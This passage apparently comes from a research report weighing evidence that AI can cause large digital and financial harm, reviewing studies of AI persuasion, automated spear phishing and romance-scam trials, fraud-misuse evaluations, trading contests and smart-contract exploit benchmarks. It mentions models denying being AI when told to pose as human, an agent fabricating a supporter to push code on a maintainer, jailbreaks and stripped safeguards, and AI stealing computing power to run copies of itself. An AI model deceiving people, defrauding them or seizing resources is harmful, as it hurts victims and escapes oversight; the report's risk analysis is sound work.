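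The failure hardly mattered when the target was human. When people's values were hidden from it, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, although it asked people in assigned roles fewer than one question every two games. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have convinced the program only 2% of the time. People were easier to persuade because they volunteered what they wanted, and because they sometimes went along with the persuader when doing so left them no worse off. In the role-playing games, their choices always served their assigned values at least as well as the program's choice would have, and served them better 19% of the time. Some of o3's success was therefore closer to helping people choose well than to manipulating them.

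The human games are also weak evidence. Each cell of the table is based on 18 to 62 games, because the researchers had to discard more than half of the trials, mostly when a target didn't start with the expected choice. In the two hidden conditions with people, o3's lead over humans could be chance. o3 also dates from April 2025, so its 6% may be a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The results show that a system can be good at changing beliefs even if it is bad at discovering them, which is more interesting than either percentage.

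### Predicting a crowd and predicting a person

Someone planning mass persuasion would like to know in advance which message will work. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. They had GPT-4 answer as if it were a representative sample of Americans, then predicted each treatment's effect by comparing its answers under different conditions. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. They stayed accurate for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

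The economist Bickley reports that the study has since appeared in *Nature*, but warns that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding people. A high correlation shows that larger predicted effects went with larger real ones, but the predicted sizes can still be wrong, since doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* is more cautious about simulated respondents in general, describing them as sometimes a fair approximation but unreliable.

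Individuals are much harder to predict. A digital twin is a language model given a long record of one person's answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that the full record made predictions about individuals only marginally more accurate. The twins did about as well as a conventional statistical program trained on roughly 75 human responses. They were also too similar to one another, probably because they all came from the same underlying model and the personal details didn't make them different enough.

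These findings are compatible, as an invented example with five people and two messages shows. The numbers are changes in agreement, in points.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | +20 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | +10 |
| Person 3 | +15 | −5 |
| Person 4 | −10 | +10 |
| Person 5 | +15 | −5 |
| Average | +8 | +2 |

A model that predicts +8 for everybody who reads A, and +2 for everybody who reads B, gets both averages right and correctly ranks A above B. But it is wrong about every individual, by an average of 10.4 points for A and 6.4 for B, and it fails to predict that A drives person 4 away. In a large group such errors cancel out. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 1,000 randomly chosen people has a standard error of about 0.6.

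In the example, sending A to everyone gains 8 points on average, and sending each person the message that suits them gains 14, so personalization adds 6 points. The real gain from personalization was 0.4. Real people may differ less than these five in which arguments move them, or they may differ a lot and the models couldn't predict which arguments would move each person. The results with digital twins make the second explanation quite plausible. It is also the more worrying one, because a later model that predicted individuals well might then be far more persuasive than anything tested so far.

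Predicting how people respond on average is enough for someone who wants to influence a million strangers and can accept failing with some of them, but it is much less useful for influencing one particular official or engineer.

### Does a model need common ground with its listener?

*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) argues that language models don't really converse. Human conversation depends on common ground, a stock of facts that both speakers hold and know they share. If two people have just seen Fred and one says "he will come", the other knows who "he" is. Each remark adds to the stock, and the speakers keep their versions consistent. Worden thinks language models have only patterns of words, so they can slip from one common ground to another mid-sentence. He blames this for their invented facts and their illegal chess moves, which Marcus attributes to the lack of a world model.

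Worden argues from linguistic theory and reports no experiments. If missing common ground made models bad at influencing people, we would expect listeners to lose patience with them. In the 2026 experiments, people could leave after two exchanges, but they stayed longer with the AI than with the coached debaters. Participants in the donation experiment also rated Claude more empathetic than the canvassers.

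Worden's own good explanation is that people instinctively attribute a mind to anything that can hold a conversation, and imagine common ground where none exists. The listener then does much to keep the conversation coherent, just as the human targets in MindGames volunteered what o3 had failed to ask. So even if Worden is right about the defect, it mainly hurts people who rely on a model's answers and doesn't protect people the model is trying to influence.

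His objection may be stronger over longer periods. These conversations lasted at most ten exchanges, and a model can keep all of a short chat in its context. Jia Tan had to stay consistent for more than two years. Romance fraud depends on weeks of contact, so it is a better test of whether a lack of common ground eventually exposes a model.

### Opponents who adapt

In *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models* (February 2026), Ankit argues that a language model produces a message that looks like an expert's without simulating how the recipient, who has their own aims, will react. An expert imagines that reaction and changes the draft accordingly. Ankit illustrates the problem by comparing chess with poker. Both chess players can see the whole position, but a poker player has to infer hidden cards from the behaviour of opponents who are adjusting to the player's own habits.

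MindGames partly supports his view. When the game hid the target's values and the target volunteered nothing, o3 did no better than chance. The persuasion experiments don't refute him either, because the debaters and the AI competed to persuade third parties, who had no strategic reason to resist. The AI persuaded 48% of those who disagreed at first, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans, but even these people weren't trying to defeat it.

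Knowledge gave people a little protection. The AI outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among better-informed participants and by 7.0 points among less-informed ones.

The first claim therefore depends on who the victim is. Influencing people who aren't on their guard seems to require very little modelling of opponents, while bargaining with a skilled negotiator, or deceiving an investigator who suspects a trick, may require a lot. The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code had been warned, and the agent responded by producing an obviously convenient supporter, as Ankit would expect of a word model. But criminals can usually choose victims who haven't been warned.

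### Whether the effects last and change what people do

Changes of opinion measured in a survey may not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. When people from the donation experiment were offered a new £1 bonus after four and a half months, their giving showed no remaining effect.

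Skeptics are therefore right that most of the effect fades, although it doesn't seem to fade at a steady rate. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the same proportion survived every month, the share left after ten months would be

0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001

or a hundredth of one percent. The later follow-up found about 14%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 26%. The two studies used different models and participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the change disappears early and a small part lasts.

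How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on the harm. An effect of 1.9 points would be of little use to a campaign that had to persuade voters a year before an election. But someone who wants a password, a payment or a signature needs the effect to last only a few minutes. Participants who donated to Save the Children had already given the money by the time their enthusiasm faded.

A more serious doubt is whether changing people's opinions changes what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and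 19.7 in the other.

So AI can change what people do, but apparently not in the same way that it changes their opinions. Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways of changing opinions and the worst of eight ways of getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the methods raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, whereas it increased signing mainly among those who did.

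The researchers also found no correlation between how much a method changed opinions and how much it changed signing. The correlations were 0.05 across 15 conditions and 0.18 across eight, but with so few points the second is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this doesn't establish that opinion and conduct are unrelated. Still, AI's large lead over debaters was in changing opinions, and that alone doesn't show how well AI would get people to act. The donation experiment is better evidence for that.

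People lose little by signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus. The first claim would be much better supported if models had persuaded people to make decisions where they had much more to lose. The researchers also paid participants to have the conversation, whereas a swindler must first get a stranger to reply. Those who ran the petition experiments suspect that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique.

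## Trials of automated phishing and romance scams

Fraud is a harder test of persuasion than getting someone to sign a petition. A scammer has to choose targets, research them, make contact, build trust, ask for something, and collect and launder the money. Phishing combines most of these steps in one fraudulent message designed to get the reader to open a link or give up a password. In a romance-baiting scam, the criminal spends weeks or months becoming the victim's friend or partner online, then steers them into a fake investment.

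If language models can carry out these stages, the social half of the first claim is stronger. When they matched human performance matters for the second claim, and how much money was stolen matters for the third.

### Choosing, researching and contacting targets

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people who had been recruited around universities and were expecting targeted marketing. They split the participants into four groups of about 25 and counted how many opened the link.

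| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted to get past filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched, written and sent by AI | 54% |
| The same, with a person free to correct it | 56% |

In similar studies a year earlier, AI had needed human help to match experts. By the end of 2024 it apparently no longer did, although the groups were so small that a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the experts wrote a single email about research jobs for their whole group, while the AI tailored each email to its recipient. An expert who researched every target might have done better, but this took the researchers about 34 minutes per target by hand, while the AI did it for about four cents.

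The agent produced accurate and useful research on 88% of its targets and profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases. But the researchers had told it each participant's university and field, which makes the right person much easier to find. They had also picked the participants, so the trial doesn't show that an agent can choose whom to approach.

In real romance scams, people still seem to do most of the work of choosing victims. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, including 115 low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking. Workers used the first few conversations to find out whether a stranger had money and seemed lonely or trusting, and the operation dropped anyone who didn't look promising. US data in NordVPN's *The cost of heartbreak* (2026) help explain why. The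 median romance-scam loss was about $2,050, but the average was about $34,000, so a small number of victims must account for most of the money.

Phishing can work without much selection or research. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a trial, run with Reuters journalists, that sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% per email sent. The trial included no emails written by human fraudsters, so we can't tell whether AI did better or worse than they would have.

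This result doesn't show that older people are harder to fool than students. The older people received template emails instead of ones about their own work, and getting several within a few days may have made them suspicious. The differences between models are also inconclusive. Emails from Meta's model got 8 clicks out of 91 and those from OpenAI's got none out of 33, but zero in 33 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 9%, about the same as the rate for Meta's.

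Defenders can use language models too. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails tested, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%, which would be too high for filtering an ordinary inbox.

### A week of conversation

If Worden is right that language models have no common ground with the people they talk to, a long enough relationship should expose the model. Gressel and colleagues tested this by asking volunteers to spend a week chatting with two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

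Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the app the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the human recommended (roughly ten people and four). They also trusted the AI more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The difference in trust is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the difference in installations is less certain. In an exact paired test, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large is about 3% if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% if nobody installed both. The kind of app also differed, as the human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool.

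The human partners the AI beat were amateurs, university staff with six hours of training. Professional scammers have months of practice, and in many compounds they work under a violent boss. This trial is therefore weaker evidence for the second claim than the contest with professional canvassers, although the trial lasted much longer.

The agent's mistakes are more informative than its score. It sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, as we should expect of a system that has lost track of what both sides know. It then apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteers accepted the excuse. A few wondered whether they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of those decided they weren't. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Perhaps they had noticed the signs earlier and explained them away,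 or perhaps the signs became obvious only in hindsight, but either way, recognising them afterwards would not have protected a victim.

A week is short, and it is unknown whether the agent could have kept up its story for three months. The agent also relied on a program that people had designed to summarise earlier days and make its timing and style less machine-like.

Scam workers already use AI for part of the trust-building stage. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly for translating, polishing messages and drafting replies. Some operations were experimenting with AI-written greetings or with one worker using AI to run several chats at once. But Gressel and colleagues heard no reports of AI handling the whole stage, let alone a complete scam.

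Automatic filters are unlikely to stop automated romance scams. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 imitation romance-baiting conversations that ended before any request for money. Meta's filter flagged 2% of these conversations, compared with 98% of imitation tax scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 19% of the romance conversations, but always for the wrong reason, such as labelling affectionate teasing as harassment. Filters can recognise the threats in a fraudulent tax demand, but most of the messages in a romance scam are kind. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were instructed to pose as human denied being AI every time they were asked directly.

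### Making the request, and giving criminals advice

Installing a free app is very different from sending a stranger one's savings. The insiders said that once a worker had won a victim's trust, a senior specialist took over to extract the money. This part of the scam is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. The specialist has to respond to the victim's doubts and decide when to press for money, which probably requires a better social world model than friendly conversation does. I know of no trial in which an AI agent has persuaded an unsuspecting person to hand over a large sum, and an ethics board should forbid one.

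The best evidence for the skeptic comes from AISI. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for help with romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. Each scenario had 12 successive questions, which covered planning, researching the victim, creating false identities, making contact, avoiding detection and expanding the scheme. The researchers sometimes hid the questions' criminal purpose. Another model graded the answers on a six-point scale that fraud experts had helped design.

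Across 20,088 tests, 88.5% of responses were refusals or too generic to use, and 5.6% contained material that a criminal could use immediately. Mai and colleagues concluded that these models were of little practical use to fraudsters unless someone put considerable effort into getting around their safeguards.

This result partly reflects refusals rather than a lack of ability. Two models whose safeguards other developers had removed gave ready-to-use material 22.5% of the time. One of them, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest predicted score for usable answers, ahead of much more capable models. Making requests look innocent instead of stating their purpose openly also raised scores by 0.86 points on average. Mai and colleagues used only basic methods of getting around safeguards, and the most recent Anthropic model they tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

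The larger problem is that AISI tested models as advisers, and an established syndicate doesn't need much advice because it already has playbooks, training courses and managers. It needs somebody to carry on thousands of conversations, each of which can look harmless to the model. The AISI results are therefore somewhat reassuring about novices who want to learn fraud from a chatbot, but much less so about experienced gangs that want to replace their typists.

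### How cheap labour makes failure affordable

An email costs so little that a scam can pay even if almost everybody ignores it. Let p be the chance that a recipient clicks, q the chance that a click leads to a payment, m the amount paid and c the cost of the attempt. The expected profit from each email is

p × q × m − c

Heiding and colleagues supply figures for an example. It assumes that

- each successful fraud brings in $136, an industry estimate
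- 2.35% of people who click end up paying, which is the median for legitimate online marketing because nobody has a credible figure for fraud
- the criminal's time costs $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage in 2023
- an expert spends 30 minutes on each email and a cent on sending it
- the AI needs one minute of human time and five cents for computing and sending
- building the system, turning clicks into payments, laundering the money and the risk of prison cost nothing.

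| Per email | Expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Expected income | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Cost | $2.74 | $0.14 |
| Expected profit | −$1.01 | $1.58 |
| Payments needed to break even | 1 in 50 emails | about 1 in 960 |

In this example, the AI makes an unprofitable business profitable without being any better at deceiving people. Heiding and colleagues estimate that such a system would cost about $16,120 to develop, which the criminal would recover after roughly 10,200 emails.

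However, the profit depends heavily on the click rate. If the rate is 4.5%, as it was for the older volunteers, and everything else stays the same, expected income falls to 14 cents per email, which only just covers the cost. The actual profit would be slightly higher, because emails without individual research should be cheaper to produce. Still, a criminal who expected to make a dollar and a half per email could easily make only a few cents.

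The example doesn't carry over to romance scams either. A syndicate that holds trafficked workers captive pays them far less than free workers would demand, and keeping up a relationship for weeks takes many more model calls than writing one email. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that forced labour was still cheaper than AI, and that this was the main obstacle to automation. I expect that to change as models get cheaper and police raid more compounds, but the example doesn't show that it already has.

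When the change comes, it may also affect who becomes a victim. Suppose that courting one person costs a syndicate $100 and one target in 50 eventually pays. The syndicate then needs to take more than $5,000 from each paying victim to make money. If AI cuts the cost to $10, the figure falls to $500, and people whom the screeners now reject as too poor become worth deceiving. (I invented these numbers, but any large fall in cost would have this effect.)

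### Getting the money out

None of these trials involved collecting or laundering money. A skeptic can argue that these steps limit fraud more than writing messages does, because criminals need bank accounts, false or borrowed identities, and money mules (people who let stolen money pass through their accounts), and an AI can't present a passport in person at a bank.

Some evidence supports this view. An 85-year-old retired doctor who had clicked in the 2025 phishing trial told the researchers that he had nearly lost money in a real scam not long before, but his bank had stopped the payment. Some scams depend on people even more directly. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints about internet crime, records about 725 cases in which fraudsters sent couriers to collect gold or cash from victims in person. These victims lost $311.8 million, an average of about $430,000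 each.

Whether cashing out would really hold AI back depends on the kind of limit it imposes. Suppose that banks block half of all payments and launderers keep 40% of the rest. In the phishing example, the AI's expected income falls from $1.72 per email to 52 cents, still nearly four times its cost. Losing a share of the takings doesn't ruin a business with such low expenses. A fixed capacity would matter more. If V is what victims can be talked into sending and K is what the launderers can move, then

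money stolen = the smaller of V and K

When K is smaller, AI lets a gang dismiss workers but doesn't let it steal more.

So far K seems to have been large. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. They also mapped an operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff made contact with victims and built trust. The other 13% did everything else, including managing the operation, extracting money, laundering it and running the computers. Laundering is therefore unlikely to take most of the effort. Replacing the 261 people who chat with victims would cut the payroll a lot, but if the remaining 39 have scarce skills, they would still limit how many victims the gang could rob.

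Cryptocurrency loosens the limit because victims can send it without a bank approving the final transfer. Recruiting mules depends partly on persuasion, so AI might help with that too, although none of these studies tested it. The skeptic is probably right that losses won't grow in proportion to the number of conversations.

This objection does little to support LeCun's argument. The need to cash out limits how much harm AI can do, but it doesn't show that the harm requires a model of the physical world. Mules provide a legal identity and a willingness to break the law, neither of which involves understanding how objects move. A courier does need to drive a car, but the scammer only has to give him an address.

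### AI's share of fraud losses

In 2025, Americans reported $20.9 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of that. The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints as related to AI, about 2% of all complaints. They involved losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total.

According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, these are complaints that contained references to AI. The figure could understate or overstate AI's role. Most victims can't tell whether software wrote the messages they received, and neither could the volunteers in the WhatsApp trial. But a complaint about a fraudster who advertised an "AI trading program" might count even if no AI was involved.

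AI's share of losses could mean all losses from scams that used AI, or only the losses that would not have happened without it. The FBI recorded $929 million in losses from romance scams, but many romance-baiting cases probably appear under cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion. The FBI attributes such fraud largely to Southeast Asian gangs that use forced labour. If most of those gangs use ChatGPT as the 34 insiders described, AI played some part in several billion dollars of losses, far more than the official $893 million. But the gangs were already stealing enormous sums before they had ChatGPT, so the additional losses due to AI could be smaller than $893 million, and nobody can work out that number from victims' complaints.

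The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, separately puts reported fraud losses in 2025 at about $16 billion, up about 25%. We can't simply add this to the FBI's total, because the FTC's database also includes reports from other government agencies, as The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* explains.

Many victims never report fraud. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate that true losses from online scams and crimes in 2025 were $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the AI figure looks like the FBI's figure for complaints mentioning AI, scaled up for underreporting. If so, it isn't independent evidence of AI's role. Americans for Financial Reform,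 an advocacy group, cites a higher FTC estimate of $195.9 billion for all fraud, adjusted similarly.

On the highest estimates, fraud against Americans already approaches the scale of catastrophe used in this report, hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of it probably has little to do with AI, and the total comes from many separate thefts rather than one event. If each victim lost roughly $40,000, the average per romance scam complaint to the FBI, AI-enabled romance scams would need about 2.5 million more victims a year to add $100 billion in annual losses. That is more than a hundred times the number of romance scam complaints the FBI received in 2025. Someone would also have to launder the money.

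## Markets and digital money as a source of funds and a target

Financial markets look like an easier source of money for an AI system than fraud, because they run on numbers, text and code, and trading doesn't require gaining a person's trust. An AI could try to make money by trading well, by stealing digital currency from the automated contracts that hold it, or by acting with other AIs to keep prices favourable. It could also move prices with false news, or steal the computing power it runs on instead of paying for it.

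Language models are poor traders but very good at emptying flawed smart contracts in simulation. Neither task requires physics, so their poor trading suggests that they lack more than a model of the physical world. The evidence bears mainly on the first claim, about digital and social harm, and the sums involved bear on the third, about catastrophe.

### Live trading contests

Nof1, a technology start-up, runs a contest called Alpha Arena, in which language models trade in live markets without human help. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that six models began the first round in October 2025 with $10,000 each. In the next round, eight models traded US technology stocks in four separate competitions, including one with high leverage (trading largely with borrowed money). HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026)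 describes a longer contest that began in April 2026 with ten models and $100,000 for each.

| Contest | Length | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies | 17 days | Qwen, +22.3% | GPT-5, a loss of over 62% |
| Alpha Arena, US technology stocks | 2 weeks | Grok 4.20, +12% on average | not stated |
| HKU, mainly currencies | 6 weeks | Qwen, +9.9% | DeepSeek, −15.1% |

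The simplest benchmark is not trading at all, which would have beaten four of the six models in the first contest. In the second, it would have beaten 26 of the 32 results, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026), and the models together lost about a third of their capital.

Grok 4.20 looks like an exception. ForkLog reports that it made a profit in all four competitions, which leaves only two profits in 28 attempts for the other seven models. If the six profits had fallen at random, the chance of any model profiting in all four competitions would have been about 1 in 300. But the competitions covered the same two weeks and the same kind of stocks, so a single lucky view of the market could have produced all four of Grok's profits.

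Contests this short can't identify a skilled trader. Suppose that a trader's average yearly gain over the benchmark is S times the standard deviation of that gain from year to year. After T years, her average gain is about

S × √T

standard errors above zero, and statisticians usually want at least 2 before they rule out luck. A very good trader might have an S of 1. She would reach 0.2 after two weeks, 0.34 after six weeks and 2 after four years. The rankings have in fact changed a lot. DeepSeek was one of only two models to make a profit in the first Alpha Arena and came last at HKU, while OpenAI's entry went from last to second between the two Alpha Arena rounds, though the versions and the markets also changed.

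Large losses are more informative, because a model has to take big risks to lose a third of its money in two weeks. ThinkAdvisor also reports that the models traded too much and made very different decisions from the same instructions. At HKU, three models made more than 1,000 trades each, and trading more did not bring higher returns.

Models did better in other tests. In *StockBench* (2025), most of them beat buying shares and holding them for four months, which returned 0.4%, and several made more than 2%. All of them also had smaller losses from peak to trough, with the best at 11% to 14% compared with 15.2% for buying and holding. The smaller losses needn't involve any foresight, since keeping a fifth of the money in cash would have cut the 15.2% to about 12%. *When Agents Trade* (2025) also found that agents often beat buying and holding, but one agent design lost 39% on Tesla shares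 with one model and gained 22% with another.

### What a market demands of a world model

LeCun's f predicts the next state of the world from its present state and one's own action. In a market the next price also depends on what everybody else does:

p(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), b(t))

where b(t) stands for the actions of all the other traders. They read the same news, watch one another and change their habits when a habit stops paying. A trader who has learned f correctly this month may therefore have it wrong the next.

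A trader also can't profit from a correct forecast that everybody shares. If everybody expects a company to announce record profits, the share price already reflects them. The trader has to know something that most others don't, or understand how they are mistaken. A language model that learned from public text and reads public news has little that other traders lack. Ankit had this situation in mind when he compared experts' work to poker.

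*LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran agents for 50 days in live stock and prediction markets. High scores on general tests did not necessarily mean good trading results, and success in one market did not carry over to the other. HKU Business School also found that the models best at reasoning or writing code were not necessarily the best traders.

These failures are evidence against a careless version of the first claim, that anything digital comes easily to language models. They don't show that the models trade worse than people, because the contests included no professional traders, and most professional fund managers fail to beat a plain index fund over the long run. Poor trading is also only slightly reassuring about harm, since a model that trades badly may still be able to steal from a market.

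### Emptying automated contracts

A smart contract is a program that holds and moves digital currency according to fixed rules. It runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. No employee approves the payments, so a flaw in the program can let a stranger take the money. In November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error to take more than $120 million from users of Balancer, a service for trading cryptocurrencies.

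Smart contracts lack most of what makes markets hard for language models. Their code is often public, and it doesn't change its behavior when someone studies it. An attacker can also copy the blockchain onto a private computer and test an attack there first. The copy serves as a nearly perfect f, so the agent doesn't need a good internal one.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models each had eight one-hour attempts at every contract. Together they broke 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. That total is a poor measure of ability, because the models may have read about many of the original attacks in training. On contracts that attackers exploited only after the models' training data ended, three models together took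 at most $4.6 million. Claude Opus 4.5 alone broke 13 of 20 and took $3.7 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the value, so the dollar figures depend heavily on which contracts were in the test.

Xiao and colleagues overstate what AI agents could have done when they conclude that agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain attacks of 2025. The researchers told the agents which contracts to attack, and they excluded attacks that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people. Their benchmark would have excluded the largest cryptocurrency theft of that year, about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, which began when attackers compromised a developer's computer.

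A second experiment is more realistic. The researchers ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. It found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation, at a cost of $3,476:

income per contract = $3,694 / 2,849 ≈ $1.30

cost per contract = $3,476 / 2,849 ≈ $1.22

The net profit was about 8 cents per contract, or $109 per successful exploit. Two successes are too few to show that the search is reliably profitable, since missing either flaw would have turned the profit into a loss. But the margin is so thin that cutting the cost of the search to a third would raise the total profit from $218 to about $2,500. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit had fallen by about two thirds in under six months, although most of GPT-5's bill was for contracts where it found nothing.

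Other people were looking for the same flaws. A real attacker used one of them to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it, and an anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by the other. Even if a contract doesn't adapt, attackers and defenders compete to find its flaws, so an easy one is unlikely to stay profitable for long.

AI models seem to be worse at finding flaws in smart contracts than at exploiting them. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a test based on 117 serious flaws. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the best model at exploiting flaws scored 72%, while the best at detecting them scored 45.6%. TechInformed notes that the exploit score comes from a smaller subset of the flaws, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) found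 that at least four of the test's supposedly serious flaws could not be exploited in practice.

Newer models are much better at exploiting smart contracts. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts whose exploitation became public after every model's training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next best model. They calculate that the simulated amount stolen has been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5.

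That trend can't continue for long. OpenAI estimates that smart contracts hold more than $100 billion. At 0.7 months per doubling, the takings would grow from $35 million to $100 billion in about eight months, or 11.5 doublings. The takings also jump whenever a new model breaks one more contract that holds a lot of money, so the doubling time is a poor forecast of real theft.

Stealing from these contracts could pay for other attacks long before the thefts were large enough to be a catastrophe. Even a theft of the full $100 billion held in all the contracts would only approach that scale, and the thief would struggle to sell the currency at its former price while everyone else was selling too.

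### Stealing the computing instead

An AI system needs computing power to run more copies of itself, and it can steal that power directly. In 2026, Google's security staff responded to several attacks in which criminals broke into companies' cloud accounts and used up their paid access to AI models. Help Net Security reports that fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day and in the worst cases reached $1 million before anybody stopped them. The criminals resell such access for between 10 cents and $25 per million tokens.

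Stolen access may sell at a steep discount, so a thief may earn much less than the $1 million that a victim is billed. But an attacker who uses the access gets its full value and has no proceeds to launder. With $1 million of access, an attacker could make about 820,000 runs like those against the 2,849 contracts, at $1.22 each, or run 200 campaigns like the one against online shops that Reuters described.

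The known thieves are people, but an AI agent could probably use the same methods. These rely on leaked passwords and poorly watched accounts, which agents have already exploited in other break-ins. The main limit is time, since the victim can cancel the password. In one case, criminals made millions of requests in about 24 hours before the victim did so.

### How traders can collude without agreeing

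Trading programs that learn by trial and error can also end up cooperating against everyone else. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) showed this in a simulated market. Its traders used Q-learning rather than language models. Q-learning is a simple method that keeps a running score for each possible action and mostly picks the one with the highest score.

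Suppose a few traders know that a share is worth more than its price. Each profits by buying, but buying pushes the price up and leaves less profit for all of them. They can cooperate as follows.

1. Every trader holds back and buys less than in ordinary competition, so the price stays low and each earns more.
2. One of them cheats by buying more, and earns even more for a while.
3. The price moves further than usual, which reveals that somebody has probably cheated.
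4. The others respond by buying aggressively for a few periods, and everybody's profit falls to the competitive level.
5. If the cheat loses more during the punishment than she gained by cheating, holding back is the better strategy.

The last step is a simple inequality. Let C be the profit per period from cooperating, D the profit from cheating once and N the competitive profit. If punishment lasts T periods and a trader values each period at δ times the one before, cheating doesn't pay when

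D − C < (δ + δ² + … + δ^T) × (C − N)

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) includes a market with two traders. If the competitive profit is 100, each trader earns 112.5 by cooperating. The paper's formulas imply that a trader who cheats earns about 126.6 for one period, while the other earns 84.4. Cheating therefore gains 14.1, and each period of punishment costs 12.5. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, one period of punishment costs the cheater 11.9 in present value, which is too little to deter cheating, but two periods cost 23.2, which is enough.

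This assumes that the others always notice cheating. If they notice less than about 61% of it (14.1 divided by 23.2), the expected punishment is smaller than the gain, and cheating becomes profitable. Real traders have to infer cheating from the price, and random buying and selling by other people can hide it. Dou and colleagues found that this kind of cooperation works only when there is little random trading and many other investors respond to the price rather than to information about the share's value.

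Under those conditions, their learning traders earned about 10% more than they would in competition, which was roughly three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make. To check that punishment was sustaining the higher profits, the researchers disturbed the price. The traders ignored a tiny disturbance, but larger ones set off about two periods of aggressive trading, much as the theory predicts.

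In noisier markets the traders also earned extra profits, but for a different reason, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". A large order can lose a lot of money through bad luck. The program then gives that action a very low score and stops trying it, so the score is never corrected. A score inflated by good luck does get corrected, because the program repeats the action until the luck averages out. As a result, all the traders trade too cautiously, which keeps profits high even though none of them punishes the others.

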